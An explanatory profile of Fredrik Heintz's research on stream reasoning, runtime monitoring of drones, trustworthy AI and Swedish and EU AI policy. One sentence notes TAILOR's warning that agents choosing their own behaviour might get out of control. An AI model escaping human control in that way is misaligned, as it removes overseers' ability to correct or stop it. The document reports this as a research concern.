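# Fredrik Heintz on trustworthy AI and European AI policy

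## Who is Fredrik Heintz, and what does he research?

Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden. He researches artificial intelligence (AI) for machines that act in the physical world, especially drones, and how to make these systems trustworthy. He has advised the Swedish government and the European Commission on AI policy, and he directs two national research centres.

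He studied computer science at Linköping, took his doctorate there in March 2009 under Patrick Doherty and became a full professor in September 2021, according to Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz, Professor*. He now heads the university's Division of Artificial Intelligence and Integrated Systems and leads its Reasoning and Learning lab. His other main posts, with dates from his staff profile, Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz*, are these:

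| Date | Post | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | Director of the graduate school of WASP, a Swedish research programme | Administration |
| 2019 | Member of the High-Level Expert Group, which published the EU's ethics guidelines for AI that year | Advice |
| 2020–2024 | Coordinator of TAILOR, an EU research network on trustworthy AI | Research and administration |
| 2023–2026 | Coordinator of TrustLLM, an EU project that trains language models | Research and administration |
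| 2024 | Member of the Swedish AI Commission, which published a national roadmap that year | Advice |
| Since January 2025 | Co-director of WASP | Administration |
| 2025 and 2026 | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report | Advice |
| Since July 2025 | Director of AI4X, Linköping's centre of excellence in AI | Research and administration |
| Since 2026 | Member of the Scientific Panel, which advises on the EU's AI Act | Advice |
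| Since May 2026 | Director of RESIST, a centre for cyber-resilient AI | Research and administration |
| Since September 2026 | Director of CHASS, a centre for drone swarms | Research and administration |

Heintz is one of many members on the advisory bodies, so their reports are not statements of his own views. In his coordinating posts, he mostly organises other people's research (TAILOR had 54 partners in 20 countries). He does much of his own research with doctoral students, of whom nine have finished and fifteen are current.

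WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, pays for a good part of this. Linköping hosts it, and the other Swedish partner universities are Chalmers, KTH, Lund, Umeå and Uppsala. The main funder is the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private foundation. Its page *WASP* puts the foundation's grant at SEK 5.1 billion for 2015–2031, and the total at about SEK 6.5 billion with contributions from universities and companies. Heintz helped write the original application. In WASP's 2023 interview *Meet Fredrik Heintz*, he called accepting the graduate school post "a career-changing decision". The school has had more than 600 doctoral students. He is now co-director of the whole programme, and has WASP grants of SEK 4 million each for research on team assignment and on drones that explore unknown surroundings.

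### Learning and reasoning

Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, to make a program that recognises cars in aerial pictures, an engineer collects thousands of pictures with the cars marked, then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the marks.

Machine reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicitly stated facts and rules, so that a person can check each step. For example, a program given the facts "car 1 is on road 7" and "road 7 is closed", and the rule "a car on a closed road is breaking the law", concludes that car 1 is breaking the law and can print its steps.

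Heintz told WASP that his group concentrates on "the combination of reasoning and learning techniques for safe and trustworthy AI". Learned systems handle messy input such as images and speech well, but no one can read their internal numbers as an argument. A reasoning system shows the steps of its argument, but its conclusions are only as good as its facts and rules, and it needs a source for those facts.

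### From sensor readings to statements

His doctoral work began with reasoning, specifically how a machine in flight gets the facts it reasons about. This field is called stream reasoning, which de Leng and Heintz (2019) define in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty* as "incremental reasoning over incrementally-available information". The program updates its conclusions each time new data comes in, rather than reasoning once over a fixed set of facts.

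A drone's sensors produce numbers (accelerations, satellite positions, pixel values), many of them noisy and some late. A logic program needs crisp statements such as "car 1 is beside car 2". This difference is the "sense-reasoning gap". In his thesis, *DyKnow*, Heintz (2009) argued that only the simplest autonomous systems can bridge it in a single step. His software, also called DyKnow, is designed to bridge it in many small steps. It is middleware, a layer that connects other programs and manages the data flowing between them.

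The standard example is an unmanned helicopter that watches road traffic. Heintz, Kvarnström and Doherty (2010) reported in *Bridging the sense-reasoning gap* that they had implemented this system and tested it on board. One process combines motion sensors and satellite positioning to estimate the helicopter's position and tilt. Another adds the angle of the camera mount to work out where the camera is pointing. Image processing can then turn patches in the colour and thermal video into objects with positions and speeds on the ground. The next step, anchoring, identifies a moving patch as a car, names it car1, and keeps that name attached to the same physical car even if it passes out of view for a while. A map database supplies statements such as "car1 is on a road", and further processes derive relations between cars. At the highest level, a program looks for patterns over time. It detects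 an overtake when car A is behind car B, then to its left, then in front of it, all within 120 seconds.

Each process publishes its results as a stream that other processes subscribe to. A subscriber attaches a policy to its stream, such as one sample every 100 milliseconds or a maximum delay. Every sample records both the time it describes and the time it arrived. In an example from *Stream Reasoning in DyKnow* (Heintz, Kvarnström and Doherty, 2009), a camera takes a picture at time 471, and information about the objects found in it reaches one recipient at 482 and another at 499. Both recipients must still treat the information as true of time 471.

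The logic also needs complete snapshots, called states, with a value for everything a rule mentions. Sensors rarely report all these values at the same time. If one reports the helicopter's speed at times 1000, 1100 and 1200 while another reports the position of its winch at 1050, 1150 and 1250, there is never a new value for both at once. DyKnow then either uses the most recent value or waits a set time for a better one, which improves the state but delays any alarm.

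### Checking a rule as data arrives

Heintz writes the rules in metric temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus operators for time. The expression *eventually[a,b] p* holds now if p is true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and *always[a,b] p* holds if p is true at every moment in that window. Without brackets, the window starts now and never ends. The expression *p until[a,b] q* holds if q becomes true within the window and p stays true up to that point.

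Heintz's (2015) slides, *Stream Reasoning using Metric Temporal Logic*, include a rule about an object labelled car1. Whenever the object is off the road or moving at 5 metres per second or less, it must begin, within 30 seconds, a 10-second stretch on the road at more than 5 metres per second. Rules like this help with anchoring, because the system can withdraw the hypothesis that the object is a car if it breaks the rule.

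The program checks such rules with progression, a method from earlier work by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza. It evaluates the parts of the current formula that the newest state settles, then rewrites the rest as a new formula for later states. If the result is *true* or *false*, the check ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the new formula and can discard the old state.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Heintz's papers. A drone must land within 60 seconds of a low-battery warning:

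**R = always (warning → eventually[0,60] landed)**

The arrow means "if … then". Readings arrive every 20 seconds, and *warning* is true only in the reading where the warning first appears.

| Time | Warning | Landed | Formula kept for the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | no | no | R |
| 20 s | yes | no | R and eventually[0,40] landed |
| 40 s | no | no | R and eventually[0,20] landed |
| 60 s | no | no | R and eventually[0,0] landed |
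| 80 s | no | no | false: violation |

At 0 seconds there is no warning, so nothing is owed and R carries over unchanged. At 20 seconds the warning creates a duty to land. By the next reading 20 of the 60 seconds will have gone, so the window that the program writes down is 40 seconds long, and it shrinks again with each reading. At 80 seconds the window closes with the drone still in the air. No later reading can mend that, so the whole formula becomes false and the monitor raises the alarm. (The procedure as printed in the thesis tests for a closed window at the start of the next round, so a literal version would raise the alarm at 100 seconds. A small shortcut removes the delay.)

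If the drone had been on the ground at 60 seconds, the landing requirement would have evaluated to true and been removed, and R would have remained in force for the next warning. If the warning stayed on, each reading would create a new 60-second requirement, but the program can merge them all into the oldest, which is always the strictest.

The program has to finish processing one state before the next arrives. Formulas can grow exponentially in the worst case, though many common ones do not. Heintz and colleagues found that, with a new state every 100 milliseconds, the helicopter's computer could keep up with between 1,500 and 3,000 formulas of one typical form.

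### What a monitor guarantees

The original formula holds over the whole sequence of states if and only if the rewritten formula holds over the remaining states, so the monitor's verdict is correct for the states it receives. The monitor can never confirm an "always" rule like R, because a later state might still break it. If no alarm has sounded, we can conclude only that the rule has held so far.

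Heintz acknowledged in the thesis, however, that the states only approximate the world. A rule that a drone's speed must never exceed a threshold applies to the sensed and approximated speed, so one bad reading sets off a false alarm. Missing readings can do the same. In the landing example, a drone that touched down at 65 seconds and took off again at 75 would have obeyed the landing rule but still set off the alarm, because no reading showed it on the ground. Heintz warned that a persistent false alarm can be worse than a missed minor fault, because the system may stall. He proposed waiting for late data and writing more forgiving rules, for example that the sensed speed must return below the threshold within a few moments, though such rules also let short real violations through.

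The rule itself can also be wrong. In an example from the thesis, a helicopter must not drop its cargo in flight. One way to write this is that cargo attached at an altitude of 7 metres or more must stay attached until the helicopter is down to 4 metres. But if the cargo falls off during the climb, below 7 metres, no alarm sounds, because the rule has not yet come into force. Checking the rule correctly would not have exposed this flaw, so someone had to think of the case. Heintz's better version ties the rule to the actions of attaching and detaching.

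A monitor only detects a failure, and other software has to respond. In Heintz's system, the helicopter cancelled its plan, hovered, and used its planning program to make a new plan from the current situation. As of 2009, he had tested this replanning only in simulation, where the software has the exact position of a dropped box.

### Uncertainty, teams and competing goals

Much of his later work on stream reasoning relaxes the assumption that each state is complete and certain. De Leng and Heintz extended progression to states with missing parts in *Partial-State Progression for Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic*. The method in their 2019 paper tracks every hypothesis that fits the data. If the landing sensor in the example above stopped reporting at 60 seconds, the monitor would carry forward two formulas, one for a drone that has landed and one for a drone that has not. The number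 of hypotheses grows, so they let the user trade precision for speed.

Heintz and Mattias Tiger, another of his doctoral students, added probabilities to the formulas themselves. *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Tiger and Heintz, 2020) develops the approach with robot safety in mind. An example in slides by Tiger (2019) replaces "the altitude is always above 3" with "the probability that the altitude is above 3 is always at least 0.99". The same slides apply the rule to a *predicted* altitude. This addresses a weakness of the plain method, which raises no alarm until the deadline has passed, even if a drone is obviously too far from the ground to land in time. The drawback is that the verdict now depends on the probabilities as well as on the sensors and the rule.

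Heintz has also worked with Fredrik Präntare on dividing agents into teams and giving each team a task so that the total value is as high as possible. This is difficult because there are so many options. For example, 20 agents can be assigned to 5 tasks in about 95 trillion ways. Their results include an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped early and still give a usable answer.

Heintz and Johan Källström, whose doctorate was a joint project with the defence company Saab, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is normally a single number, but Källström and Heintz gave their agents several goals at once so that, for example, a simulated opponent in pilot training can change its priorities during an exercise without being retrained. Heintz also co-wrote a published reply to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company,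 who had defended using a single number. He told WASP that real problems have several dimensions, and that fixing their weights in advance prevents a search for good trade-offs. A single number works well enough once someone has settled the trade-off, so his objection applies when nobody has done so or when priorities shift.

### RESIST and CHASS

Since 2026 Heintz has directed two national centres, each with SEK 60 million over six years from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. According to KTH's *Call for Proposals* (2025), the funding for one of the centres, RESIST (Resilience and Security for Trustworthy AI Systems), is split into SEK 40 million and a further SEK 20 million, and the full amount depends on a midterm evaluation.

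RESIST won against four other applications. According to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, it aims to keep the main parts of an AI system working even after an attacker has got in. The research covers verifiable AI, security guarantees for systems in use, AI-assisted software development, and groups of AI agents spread over many machines. Lund and Örebro universities and the research institute RISE take part, along with companies such as Ericsson, Saab and Siemens Energy. Heintz told Linköping University (2025) that many of the risks are hard to anticipate and that people learn what they need only once they are exposed to them. That is an argument for putting resilience ahead of prevention, and it fits with his thesis, which was about noticing failures in flight.

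CHASS, the Center for Heterogeneous Adaptive Swarm Systems, aims to make air, land and sea drones work as one unit. It plans to develop a common operating system for swarms and modular drones that partners can build from reusable and 3D-printed parts, and to study how people direct a swarm. The test scenarios in Linköping University's *Research at CHASS* range from large-scale mapping through search and rescue to protection against hostile swarms. The large industrial partners are Saab, Sectra Communications and BAE Systems Hägglunds, which the funder values for their "dual-use" (civilian and military) relevance.

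These partners make human control a practical question. The centre wants missions with minimal human intervention. Heintz told Linköping University (2026) that all relevant applications involve people to a significant degree, but that a person can hardly stay in the loop throughout where communication is impossible. In his view, "it is still humans who assign the mission" and set the limits on what the drones may do. Human control then depends largely on how well those limits are written and checked. The cargo rule raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Stefan Larsson of Lund University, a partner in the centre, has pointed to unresolved legal and governance questions.

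RESIST held its launch on 1 October 2026 and CHASS on 25 November, so both still have more plans than results. On 2 December, Linköping University announced that Heintz will also lead the Robotics Institute of Sweden, a new cluster of excellence in robotics and AI.

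## What does he mean by trustworthy AI, and how would he build it?

Heintz takes his definition of Trustworthy AI from the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group published on 8 April 2019. In his lecture slides *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Heintz (2024) shortens it to "legal, ethical and robust". A lawful system respects all applicable laws, an ethical one respects ethical principles and values, and a robust one works reliably, both technically and in its social setting. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a drone can follow every safety rule its monitor checks and still film people illegally.

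The ethical part rests on four principles:

- **Respect for human autonomy:** AI should complement and empower people.
- **Prevention of harm:** it should protect their physical and mental integrity.
- **Fairness:** it should spread benefits and costs justly.
- **Explicability:** its capabilities and purposes should be open, and people should be able to get explanations.

From these the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines end with a list of questions for developers and deployers, which the European Commission planned to pilot in summer 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for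 Trustworthy AI* (2019).

The Commission had set up the group of 52 members, including Heintz, in June 2018 to write these guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. The definition is therefore a negotiated text that Heintz helped to write and then adopted for his own work.

### The charge of ethics washing

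Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and another member of the group, called the guidelines a case of "ethical white-washing" as soon as they came out, in his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). At a conference, he described ethics washing as companies cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation (*Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, Times Higher Education).

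His evidence came from inside the group. In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. He also objected that they no longer contained non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should rule out whatever their benefits. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Häggström had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group left out, so he was not a neutral observer.

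Metzinger qualified his attack in the same op-ed by calling the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and in 2021 he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2019) presented the guidelines as one stage in "a continuous journey" towards a governance framework. The EU later passed the AI Act, which is binding and bans some uses outright. This supports her reading and weakens the claim that the guidelines served to delay regulation, but it does not show that companies had no influence on the text. Heintz does not seem to have answered Metzinger in public.

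Metzinger also called the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Heintz uses, "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. Heintz's use of the phrase is defensible if it is shorthand for properties that give people good reason to rely on a system. But the shorthand makes it easy to forget the company behind the system, and technical tests cannot make a dishonest operator trustworthy.

### TAILOR and its roadmap

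"We don't want any AI: we want AI that we can trust," Heintz told Linköping University (2020) when the EU chose TAILOR for funding. The network was to work out the science behind the definition. It received about 12 million euros, out of 50 million for four research networks and a project to coordinate them. More than 130 universities and organisations had applied to join. When TAILOR started in September 2020, about 100 more labs joined its 54 partners as network members.

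One of the network's five research programmes dealt directly with trustworthiness. The others covered combining different kinds of AI, deciding how to act, learning and reasoning among other agents, and "AutoAI", which automates the choice and tuning of AI methods so that non-experts can use them. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the network produced more than 100 articles in its first 18 months. Just over 14 of them are recorded as joint work by two or more partners. That is a small share for a network meant to reduce fragmentation, though the pandemic prevented in-person meetings.

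TAILOR divided trustworthiness into six dimensions. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, in the draft of its first version, lists open problems for each:

| Dimension | Examples of open problems |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Measuring how well people understand an explanation |
| Safety and robustness | Estimating how often, how badly and when a system will fail |
| Fairness, equity and justice | Choosing a suitable measure of fairness and tracing the causes of bias |
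| Accountability and reproducibility | Attributing harm to a person or group; getting the same result twice |
| Privacy | Anonymising data so that attackers cannot undo it |
| Sustainability | Cutting the energy that large models use |

Human oversight, the first of the seven requirements, has no dimension of its own. It comes up in the programme on deciding how to act, where TAILOR warned that agents that choose their own behaviour might get out of control.

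TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) lists Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer as the roadmap's main authors, so its recommendations are not simply Heintz's. They are addressed above all to the European Commission, whose research programmes up to 2030 TAILOR hoped to influence. The other main audience is industry, which TAILOR wanted to give methods for assessing whether systems comply with the guidelines, repairing those that don't, and designing new ones that do.

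TAILOR's short-term recommendations were to develop ways to measure trustworthiness, notations that both people and machines can use, and methods that combine explicit models of the world with learning from data. Its long-term goals included tools that keep auditing a system in use and correct problems as they appear, and "adjustable autonomy". A robot that cannot press a lift button can already ask a person for help, and TAILOR wanted agents to also ask when they could carry out a decision but it looks unethical.

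The roadmap is a research agenda and not yet a standard. A company could not use it to certify a product, because it contains no pass marks, and TAILOR left priorities and timing to a second version. Heintz told Linköping University (2022) that it was a first step towards standardisation and would show funders and decision-makers how many research problems remained. He also complained that lawyers write many of the EU's legal proposals without expert knowledge of AI. "Legislation and standards must be based on knowledge," he said, and he wanted basic research to have priority. Researchers who would benefit from that funding drew up the list of problems, which is a reason for someone else to set the priorities, though it doesn't make the problems less real.

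### The argument for combining learning and reasoning

Heintz's case for his own approach runs through his lectures and TAILOR's grant text. Reconstructed as premises, it is:

1. People can trust an AI system only if someone can check its behaviour.
2. Learning alone does not make behaviour checkable.
3. Reasoning alone does not scale to messy data.

Trustworthy AI therefore has to combine learning and reasoning. The abstract of *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a 2022 University of Regensburg lecture, describes the aim as joining the power of data-driven methods with the "formal guarantees and general solutions" of reasoning. TAILOR added optimisation, the search for the best option within given limits.

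Heintz has become less categorical about the need for integration. In the grant text on CORDIS, integration is "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness. By 2024, he had written that trustworthiness "will most likely require" integration.

There are two different ways to combine them. One puts logic inside the learning system. In a keynote that WASP summarised, Luc De Raedt, a leading researcher on this approach, described a method in which neural networks supply the probabilities of simple statements and a layer of logic combines them. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 that an object is a pedestrian and 0.8 that it is on the road, and the car's rule is to brake for pedestrians on the road. If the two judgements are independent, the rule applies with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If braking was the right answer, training can use the rule to raise both estimates.

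The other way is to leave the learned system unchanged and add a separate checker outside it. The flight monitors in Heintz's stream reasoning research work this way.

### Testing the premises

The assessment below is analysis and not Heintz's own view.

Trust requires some check on behaviour, but the check need not be a proof. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, before anyone understands how. TAILOR itself counted careful estimates of failure rates as a route to safety, and testers can produce these for a purely learned system. But such estimates hold only while conditions resemble the test, and rare disasters may never show up in it. Premise 1 is therefore plausible if it is read broadly enough to allow statistical evidence, but it then supports formal reasoning less than Heintz needs.

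Some of the evidence for premise 2 is out of date. The roadmap said in 2022 that language models could not perform "even very simple deductions", and a 2024 slide by Heintz states that ChatGPT "cannot count or draw logical conclusions". Large learned models can now do both. They gained these abilities partly through scale (more data, more computing power and bigger networks) and partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which trained them to work through long chains of steps. Neither method needed the kind of built-in logic that De Raedt recommends. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced with the help of an AI model.

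But a capable system may still be hard to check. A headline on AIhub (2026), a news site run by AI researchers, described Alpöge's result as "a proof no human can read". Mathematicians can address this problem, as they did for other AI-made proofs in 2026, by having the learned model write its proof in a formal language. A separate program, the checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The model can make any number of bad guesses because the checker rejects them, so people have to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem.

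This is the best evidence for Heintz's general idea, since it pairs learning with reasoning and gives a guarantee that learning alone would not. It also suggests that the outside checker may be enough, without building logic into the network, at least where a model has time to try again.

The method depends on an exact statement of what to check. A theorem is an exact statement, and "Stay at least 3 metres above the ground" nearly is, apart from sensor errors. There is no agreed statement of fairness. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who will need a long stay. In group A, 50 of 100 patients will need one, and in group B, 20 of 100. A perfect model flags exactly those patients. It is fair by one common measure because it makes no errors in either group, but it is unfair by another, demographic parity, because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. To satisfy demographic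 parity by flagging 35 patients in each group, the hospital would have to miss 15 in group A who need a long stay and flag 15 in group B who do not.

In the 2022 interview, Heintz asked whether justice means giving everyone equal resources or giving each person what they need to reach the same level, and he noted that philosophers have debated this for hundreds of years. A program can verify either rule, but people have to choose between them, and more reasoning software will not change that. His combination can enforce an ethical choice once someone has made it, so it covers the robust part of his definition much better than the ethical part.

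Premise 3 is the strongest. Nobody has written rules that identify a car from raw pixels as well as a learned system does. TAILOR also pointed out that writing domain knowledge by hand is laborious, and even harder for social situations. The exceptions are tasks such as timetabling, where the facts are already structured and reasoning and optimisation may need no learning.

The premises support "most likely" better than "the only way". The case for combining methods is strong for a drone or a robot, which needs both perception and firm limits. It is weaker for a system whose purpose nobody can specify exactly. Such a system has to rely more on testing, appeals and human review.

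### Explaining decisions

Heintz argued for explanations before the guidelines existed. In *Ödesfråga att Europa når ifatt AI:s supermakter*, an op-ed about Europe's need to catch up with the AI superpowers, Blix and Heintz (2018) wrote that robots should show the grounds for their actions so that people can overrule them. They saw this as central to avoiding discrimination, because an AI that takes the world as it is today may repeat the discrimination already in it.

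He then worked on the idea with Stefan Larsson, who studies technology and law. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020), they distinguished algorithmic transparency from the wider notion of transparency *in AI*, and argued for the wider one. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), which they wrote with five more co-authors, treats explainability as only one of four facets of transparency.

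Publishing a model's code and its millions of internal numbers would make the algorithm transparent, but a patient whom the model turned down for treatment would learn nothing from them. The patient needs a reason they can accept or contest, and an auditor needs records of many decisions. In its roadmap, TAILOR similarly asked researchers to treat developers, experts, regulators and citizens as different audiences. So a logic program's printed list of steps, which Heintz values, is only a start, because the steps still have to make sense to the person who reads them.

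### Keeping data and models fair

Heintz has also worked on fairness in health data with Resmi Ramachandranpillai, Md Fahim Sikder and David Bergström. Hospitals cannot freely share patient records, so researchers train a generative model on the real records and use it to produce artificial ones. If the real records are biased, the artificial ones will normally be biased too.

In *Hybrid AI for Trustworthy AI*, Heintz (2022) described a way to change this with a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces artificial records, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Besides the usual aim of realism, the group sought to represent subgroups of patients adequately and to reduce the link between sensitive attributes, such as race, and the outcomes that a model predicts.

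They tested it on a public database of intensive-care patients. They used the artificial records to predict deaths in intensive care, deaths in hospital, and stays of more than three or seven days. They then compared white and Black patients on how often the model predicted the outcome and how well it ranked patients by risk. They also measured accuracy, because a fair data set can still be useless. Using several measures is sensible because they easily conflict, but the group still had to decide which to include.

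A model can also become unfair after it goes into use, because the data change. Suppose a model flags every patient over 70. In January, 30% of the patients in each of two groups are over 70, so the model flags both groups at the same rate. By June, the figures are 40% and 25%, so the gap in flagging is 15 percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed. Heintz's 2026 work on StreamFair is about keeping a model fair as the data change.

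Other researchers have found weaknesses in work on fair stream learning. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, observed that existing methods typically optimise one specific measure of discrimination and deal separately with data in which one outcome is rare. *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning* adds that researchers mostly evaluate their methods on the same score that the methods optimise. A good score then shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the model became unfair in some other way. StreamFair, like its competitors, therefore needs testing on measures that it did not train for.

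### TrustLLM

TrustLLM applies Heintz's programme to large language models. It aims to build an open and sustainable model, at first for the Germanic languages, and to produce better training data, more efficient training and a set of tests for trustworthiness. Heintz gave the motivation on a 2024 slide: "Can you Trust ChatGPT? No!" He objected that ChatGPT's makers revealed very little about the training data, that it confidently made things up, and that its references could be false, though he added that it was still useful.

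The project divides factual correctness into three problems. The first is getting fixed facts right, such as who invented a certain technique. The second is handling facts that change over time. The footballer Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2017 and for Juventus in 2018, so a model that has learned only "Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" will be wrong about 2018. The third is combining facts from several sources through several reasoning steps.

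Heintz has complained that ChatGPT could not reason and that training data is hidden. Better models can overcome the first problem, but improving a model does not reveal what it was trained on, so openness is the more durable part of TrustLLM's case. The project also needs its tests, because openness does not make a model accurate.

### Robots that notice when they are about to fail

The largest project in this line is the Robotics Institute of Sweden. According to Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026), it will receive SEK 425 million over five years from the Swedish Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova, and could be extended for five more. That is about seven times the grant for either RESIST or CHASS. Eight universities take part, and companies and other partners will provide places to test robots, including underground mines, dense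 forests and active building sites.

Heintz told the university that robots can now learn new tasks but are "not yet reliable because they don't know when they're wrong". The institute aims to build robots that detect when something is about to go wrong and recover. His claim is a narrower and better version of premise 2, because it depends only on whether learned systems can recognise their own mistakes rather than on what they cannot do.

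His 2022 slides outline how a robot might do this. A monitor on a drone checks rules against uncertain and predicted positions, as in his work with Tiger, and also compares the drone's earlier predictions with what happened. Suppose the drone predicted that it would now be at 10 metres, give or take half a metre, but it is at 7. It may not have broken any safety rule yet, but its model of its own flight is clearly wrong, perhaps because of wind or a damaged rotor. It can slow down or land before the error becomes dangerous.

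This works only if the drone's estimate of its own uncertainty is about right. If it had predicted 10 metres give or take 5, the monitor would have detected nothing, whereas a margin of only a centimetre would set off the alarm constantly. Good estimates need data, and Heintz acknowledged that the problem is hardest where data are scarce, which is likely to include many of the mines and forests where he wants robots to work. Recovery is also a problem, because although a drone can often hover while it makes a new plan, a machine halfway through felling a tree cannot simply stop.

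The institute will also employ researchers from the humanities and social sciences to study how robots change work, how to apply the AI Act in practice, and who is responsible when a robot fails.

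## What does he want Sweden and Europe to fund and teach?

Heintz has long argued that Sweden needs a comprehensive AI strategy, as Linköping University (2023) reported when he joined the Swedish AI Commission, which drew up a national roadmap. He wanted to raise the lowest level of understanding across society because "a chain is no stronger than its weakest link". He also wanted education at every level to give people the skills they will need.

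### The Swedish AI Commission's roadmap

The government appointed the Commission on 7 December 2023. Carl-Henric Svanberg, chairman of the truck maker AB Volvo, led its eleven members, including Heintz. Their report was due in July 2025, but they handed it over on 26 November 2024 because they thought the political decisions were urgent.

In *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024), the Swedish AI Commission warned that the country was falling behind. In one year Sweden had dropped from 17th to 25th in the Global AI Index, which compares 83 countries, and it ranked 57th for government strategy. The Commission largely blamed weak central leadership. Swedish governments leave many decisions to agencies, regions and municipalities, which works badly for a technology that affects all of them at once. The Commission asked for a task force in the Prime Minister's Office and a national strategy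 by spring 2025.

The Government of Sweden published *Sweden's AI Strategy* in February 2026. The table compares the Commission's main proposals with the measures in that strategy and in the government's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*.

| Area | Main proposals | Cost over five years (SEK million) | Government measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Centres of excellence, 600 PhDs with AI expertise in ten years, posts for visiting researchers | 3,275 | Plans for at least SEK 100 million a year for AI in new clusters of excellence |
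| Public services | An "AI workshop" where public bodies build and share AI services | 2,205 | Work on the workshop, which should be fully operational in 2030 |
| Skills | Free access to tested AI tools, public education, training for university teachers | 2,112 | Permanent funding for short AI courses for professionals |
| Computing power | Computers for training and running AI models, and an "AI factory" mainly for smaller companies | 1,505 | Part of the funding for an AI factory, Mimer, at Linköping University |
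| Data | Fewer secrecy barriers between authorities, a guidance service for public data | 20 | Money for the guidance service, and a planned law on data sharing |

The 75 proposals, which are the committee's rather than Heintz's own, would cost SEK 11.5 billion over five years and SEK 16.7 billion over ten. Heintz himself had called for wider public understanding of AI and for AI content in all university courses, "not just the technical ones".

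The AI workshop is the Commission's answer to an ageing population. The Commission cited an estimate that public services will soon have to deliver 125% of today's welfare with 75% of today's staff, which would require two-thirds more from each employee. A small municipality has the same duties as a large one but cannot afford its own AI team. Through the workshop, it could reuse a service that another authority had built, or ask for help from a team of experts.

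The computing budget includes money for training AI models and for using them. Training a large model can take months, whereas a model in use has to answer many people within fractions of a second. The Commission wanted one-off payments of SEK 300 million for training and SEK 200 million for use, plus about SEK 345 million for Sweden's share of the AI factory, for a total of about SEK 845 million in the first year. Operation and upgrades would then cost SEK 165 million a year.

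The government has committed much less. The 2026 budget contained SEK 479 million for AI and data, with about SEK 500 million a year to follow until 2030, according to *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025) by TechSverige, the trade association for Swedish technology companies. That is roughly SEK 2.5 billion over five years, about a fifth of what the Commission asked for. The comparison is rough because the government also pays for AI through other programmes. For example, it has told Vinnova, its innovation agency, to spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 on a digitalisation programme that includes industrial AI.

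The Commission had warned that carrying out half of its proposals would not bring half of the benefit, because they depend on each other. This is convincing for some proposals, such as the AI workshop, which needs authorities that can share data. It is less convincing as a claim about all 75, since a graduate school can train researchers whether or not the secrecy rules change.

The government wants Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI countries. AI Sweden (2026), the national centre for applied AI, welcomed the goal but said the measures announced so far would not be enough to reach it. TechSverige (2026) wanted clearer priorities and money set aside for the work. It is too early to judge the results, most of which the OECD describes as expected rather than observed.

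Research was the largest item in the roadmap, so academic members of the Commission had a stake in it. Heintz's Robotics Institute of Sweden is one of the new clusters. He helped make the case for this kind of funding, although the Commission itself did not award him the money.

### What the critics say

Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) objected in *The Swedish AI Commission’s Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero* that the Commission never asked whether AI is the right tool. The Commission did write that not every problem is best solved with AI. But it also wanted the government to push authorities to use AI, for example by making them report on how they are introducing it.

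Lund University discussed this problem in its *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), a formal response to the government. It saw an unspoken assumption that AI makes everything better, and warned that reporting without critical evaluation could make AI an end in itself. Suppose a municipality is slow to issue building permits because applicants keep forgetting one document. An AI system would look good in the report and a clearer form would not, even though the form might solve the problem more cheaply.

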